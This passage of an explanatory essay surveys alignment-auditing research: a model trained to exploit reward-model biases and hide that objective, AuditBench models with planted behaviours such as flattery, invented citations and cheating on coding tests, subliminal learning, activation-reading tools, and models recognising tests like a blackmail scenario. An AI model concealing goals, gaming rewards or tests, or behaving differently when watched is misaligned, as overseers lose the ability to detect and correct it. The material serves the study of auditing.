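GPT-4o also wrote the guides and scored the replies. Cho and colleagues checked its scoring with another company's model, which gave similar results, and with eight experienced tutors, who agreed with it more closely on caring than on usefulness. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and they were more useful when it used its guide from the exchanges than when it used general teaching tips from two university websites. The exchanges had therefore supplied something specific to mathematics. The study shows that a language model can find patterns in experts' behaviour and state them in a way that helps beginners, but not that the experts were unable to state them.

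The tutors received instructions with a few examples, while the grandmasters received only examples. A language model could study AlphaZero's puzzles and write a guide to each concept, but even a good guide might not help. A novice tutor already knows how to praise a child, whereas a chess player told to provoke a weakness before retreating still has to see which weakness will matter fifteen moves later. Researchers could test this by giving some players the guide, some the puzzles and some both.

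### What people could have told the machine

In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (Communications of the ACM, 2021), Kambhampati objects to making machines learn from examples what people could tell them. He accepts that nobody can state how to recognise a face, so machines have to learn it from data. But researchers had also used billions of examples to train a system to solve Rubik's Cube, which has simple rules. He had also heard that companies were turning their written procedures into data so that a system could learn the procedures from the data. He compares such a system to a new employee who refuses to be told how the company works and insists on finding out by watching.

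Kambhampati uses "Polanyi's revenge" to mean the harm done when people stop giving machines the explicit knowledge they have. Cheng cites the essay in support, as if the phrase meant the failure of expert systems.

AlphaZero is a difficult case for this complaint. Its makers gave it the rules of chess but withheld centuries of advice, and it spent part of its training rediscovering the twelve most popular human openings. Some of the advice might have held it back, although rediscovering the openings looks wasteful. A program with the queen's value fixed at nine points would have had more trouble finding the sacrifice in the bishop puzzle. Withholding advice makes sense when a machine can test strategies in millions of games and the advice may be wrong, but people then have to work to recover what the machine has learned.

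A hospital can't let a system learn by making millions of mistakes, as AlphaZero did in its games against itself. Kambhampati describes a commercially approved system for detecting skin cancer that often misjudged harmless moles with a surgeon's ink marks beside them. A dermatologist could have explained in one sentence that ink is not a symptom, but a system that learns only from labelled pictures can't use that explanation. Language models have since met part of Kambhampati's complaint, because people can give them written instructions.

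## Auditing a language model with a hidden objective

AlphaZero's developers knew its objective because they had trained it to win at chess. An auditor of a language model may not know what objective the model has learned, and the model may also have learned to hide it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that tested whether auditors could uncover such an objective. One group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about that training tried to discover it.

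### How the researchers hid the objective

Late in training, companies usually have a language model write many answers and adjust its weights to favour those that score well. People cannot grade so many answers, so a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they would prefer. Reward models make mistakes. If one overrates long answers, for example, the language model will learn to write long answers. Marks and colleagues trained their model to exploit such mistakes by doing whatever it had learned reward models score highly.

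Later researchers who worked with the model describe how its makers did this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The training had three parts:

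1. The model read invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases of reward models. According to these documents, reward models like recipes to include chocolate and dislike advice to see a doctor.
2. The researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when it answered users.
3. They trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal what it was doing.

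Hiding the objective also helped the model pursue it, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

The rebuilt model also acted on the biases left out of the second part of its training, although it had only read about them. Separate habits would not extend to new cases in this way, so this is some evidence of the single inner cause that Davies's strict definition of tacit knowledge requires. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that was active when the model gave needless decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote, and when it read the invented documents. But the feature also responds to chemistry, and nobody switched it off to see whether these behaviors stopped.

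### Questions, features and data

The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill, but researchers have since repeated the game many times with AI auditors, which shows more clearly what each kind of evidence contributes.

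Direct questions achieve little because the model has learned to deflect them. But its concealment training concerned its replies as an assistant, so an auditor can instead have it write the user's next message, or continue a passage that describes an assistant's odd behaviour in the third person. In the original model, the first method revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2 per cent of samples and the second in 11.4 per cent. Even these low rates can be enough if the auditor samples repeatedly. If the samples are independent, 20 attempts with the second method have a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.886²⁰) of producing at least one revealing sample, compared with 21 per cent for the first, though the auditor still has to recognise it. In the rebuilt model, both methods almost always failed after the concealment training.

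Sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into features, provided a second kind of evidence. Researchers found features for reward-model bias at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the model had begun its reply. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors in earlier work succeeded only with an autoencoder whose training text included the invented documents. They suggest that such an autoencoder may have worked partly as a complicated way to search that text.

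The training data gave the plainest evidence because it included documents that described the biases outright. AI auditors who could search only the text from the first part of training often searched for "reward model" and found these documents almost immediately. Auditors who could also search the later data did worse because they expected to find the cause there and spent most of their time on it.

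Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports that a single AI auditor with all these tools solved the game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and combining the findings of many auditors raised the rate to 42 per cent. Both figures may overstate how well the auditors perform, because the researchers had also used this game to develop them.

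### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

An auditing method's success on one model may depend on how that model's makers planted the objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore made 56 models for *AuditBench*, using 14 behaviours such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in some models with documents that described it and in others with conversations that demonstrated it, and combined each approach with a weaker or stronger form of concealment training.

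The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of its guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Reports of test conversations that another auditing program had held | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
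| A helper writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper writes the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |

The three most effective tools do not use the model's internals, though they require more control over its input than a chat window offers. Tools that do use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by more than three points. On models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool added more than 2.1 points over conversation alone.

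Auditors did not always reach the right answer, even with good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test results. The auditors' sparse autoencoder results included features for competitive programming problems, but they kept asking general questions about puzzles. Trying to make the models more honest hurt the audits, because the altered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the auditors investigated those faults.

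These success rates don't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model, since the auditors had ten guesses and every model had a planted behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, and two harmless models are a weak test, because an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

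### Turning activations into sentences

Auditors could use a model's internals much more easily if a tool described them in words. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained such models on questions with known answers, such as what instructions the other model had received or which words had come just before. It then applied the oracles to models that were concealing information, a task they had not been trained on.

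Some of those models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle's advantage was smaller, 59 per cent against 52.

An oracle can also fail without the auditor noticing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. The absence of a concept from an oracle's answers is therefore poor evidence that the model does not represent it.

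Oracles need training questions with known answers, and an auditor must think of the right thing to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid both requirements with a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two language models:

1. The verbaliser receives one activation, meaning the whole list of numbers at one token and layer, and writes a short description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original list.
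3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close, and improves the reconstructor at the same time.

The idea is that a description must contain much of what was in the activation if someone can rebuild the activation from it. The researchers measure success by comparing the reconstruction with a guess that always gives the average activation:

score = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared error of the average)

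Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). The average has a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor returns (0.7, 0.2) for the first, its squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. If its reconstruction of the second has the same error, the score is 1 − 0.13/0.5 = 0.74. The autoencoders the researchers trained for Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

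An autoencoder applied to the model with the hidden objective produced descriptions that sometimes named the fictitious Oxford study, though the autoencoder's training text did not include the invented documents. AI auditors with this tool could find the objective without access to training data. The website Noqta gives their success rate as 12 to 15 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without it. The tool helped auditors see that the odd behaviours they had found were attempts to exploit reward models, but it did not help them find many more of these behaviours.

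The results depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. Those from near the middle of the model included references to reward models, but those from two-thirds of the way through referred only to individual biases.

### Reading or composing?

A verbaliser's fluent description of an activation may come from the activation or from the verbaliser's own knowledge. In the hidden-objective audit, the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already encoded information about the Oxford study. A small cue in the activation might have been enough for the verbaliser to supply the rest. The description would still help an auditor, because the knowledge came from the audited model's training, but it would not show that the model was using this knowledge when it put chocolate in a recipe.

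Translators invent details. Given a text about Korean historical records, one autoencoder named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more often true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false claims.

A translator could also describe the text the model is reading but reveal little about how the model processes it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection to such methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites as evidence a study in which publicly released autoencoders acted largely as summarisers and relied heavily on invented quotations. Even a description that allows an activation to be reconstructed accurately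 can identify the activation without explaining what the model does with it, a criticism stated in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

Interventions give better evidence that the descriptions reflect something in the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with a mouse or a house instead.

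That change might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second test, the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the same procedure made odd numbers much more common, though neither word specifies which number to write. However, the model's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt.

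In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations contain knowledge that the model cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a writer's age or native language, or the period of a book. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a stronger reader could get the same information without looking inside the smaller model.

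The descriptions were less useful for finding causes. In one test, Qwen wrongly answered a question that came with a misleading hint, and a judge used the description to decide whether Qwen would have answered differently without the hint. Neither a better autoencoder nor training beyond the early stages improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding that several tools of this kind were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing a prompt would change what a model did. On some other tests, longer training made the descriptions less informative even as the reconstructions improved. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training reduced false claims, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

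Giving a translator the difference between two models' activations for the same text can keep it from merely summarising that text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that this revealed the secret word of most models that had learned to conceal one. The method was better at detecting training that had made a model misaligned than a baseline that used only outputs, but it was worse than the best existing methods.

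For now, an auditor should treat such a sentence as a hypothesis, though it can be a very useful one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

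### Why reading the training data is not enough

In the hidden-objective game, a person who found the right documents could read what was wrong. But training data can also change a model in ways that no reader could detect. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and trained a second model, the student, on the lists. When they asked the student for its favorite animal, it often named the teacher's, but only if the two models had the same starting point.

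The lists convey the preference only to a student that shares the teacher's weights, much as Cummins's directions lead to a house only in the right surroundings. They do not contain the preference in any code that a person could look up, so an auditor who had the lists but not the student's starting weights could not tell what they would teach the student.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reproduced the effect in two families of small models but found it fragile. It occurred when they trained a low-rank adapter, the kind of small add-on that Taalas's chip can hold, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the adapter's size, and the best size differed between animals.

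The transfer also depended on the instructions that preceded each conversation. A Qwen model normally named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training with Qwen's standard instructions on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named the wolf in up to 50.4 per cent of answers when given those instructions, but in only about 13 per cent when the researchers left them out. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. It still makes auditing harder, because someone who tested the model without the standard instructions would have seen almost nothing unusual.

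In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass safety screening for harmful content and still make a model misaligned.

### How much access does an auditor need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor can use | Example from the hidden-objective audits |
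|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for inputs the auditor chooses | Having the model write a user's message |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as activations | Translating activations into sentences |
| White-box | All weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Training a new autoencoder from the model's own weights |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation and the developer's own test results | Finding the invented Oxford documents |

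Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor cannot examine the model separately from any filters around it, and the model's explanations of its own decisions are unreliable.

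Their example of what internal access adds is a model that may pander to users' politics. An auditor who only asks questions can collect examples in which it does not pander. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against pandering, because the model could hardly adjust its answers to a difference it did not represent. As with race in the X-ray models, a successful classifier would not show that the model used the information.

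Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests remotely without being able to copy the weights, or work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear plants.

Defenders of black-box audits reply that people outside the company care about what a system does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, and that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. Internal evidence, by contrast, may include false details introduced when a the model's internal states are translated into words, or features that don't affect its behaviour. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

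The experiments give mixed evidence on whether auditors need more than a model's outputs. In *AuditBench*, the best tools used only the models' outputs, but Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The right level of access depends on the claim the audit has to support. Outputs alone can prove that a model has a fault, such as unequal error rates in an X-ray model. They are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden objective, because the model may behave well in every conversation the auditor tries.

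### When the model recognises the test

A black-box test shows how a model behaves in ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way when tested. Language models increasingly detect that they are being tested, and their output does not always mention it. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model is given information that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, to see whether it will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and wrote nothing about a test, but the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

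Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. In each of 16 tests, they translated activations at 50 random places in each response into descriptions. In ten of the tests, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test in more than 5 per cent of its responses. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this in writing. The method also flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests.

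Nobody can check these readings against what the model represented, so the researchers tested whether the readings changed when they tried to change what it represented. They found fewer signs of recognition after rewriting the prompts to be more realistic. The signs also increased or decreased as expected when they altered the activations to strengthen or weaken recognition. These results support using the method to compare tests, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate. In the blackmail test, recognition appeared less often in the descriptions than in the model's own writing.

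Test recognition weakens good results more than bad ones. A model that blackmails an engineer in a test has shown that it can do so, but one that declines may have done so because it recognised the test, and might act differently with a real engineer. To check, an auditor can make the test harder to recognise, or suppress the recognition inside the model, and see whether the behaviour changes.

In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried the first approach on audits of whether models cheat at programming tasks, giving an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code from real use. Their score for how well the audits pass as real conversations rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent, while the rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about those audits, but even the improved versions were usually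 easy to tell from real use.
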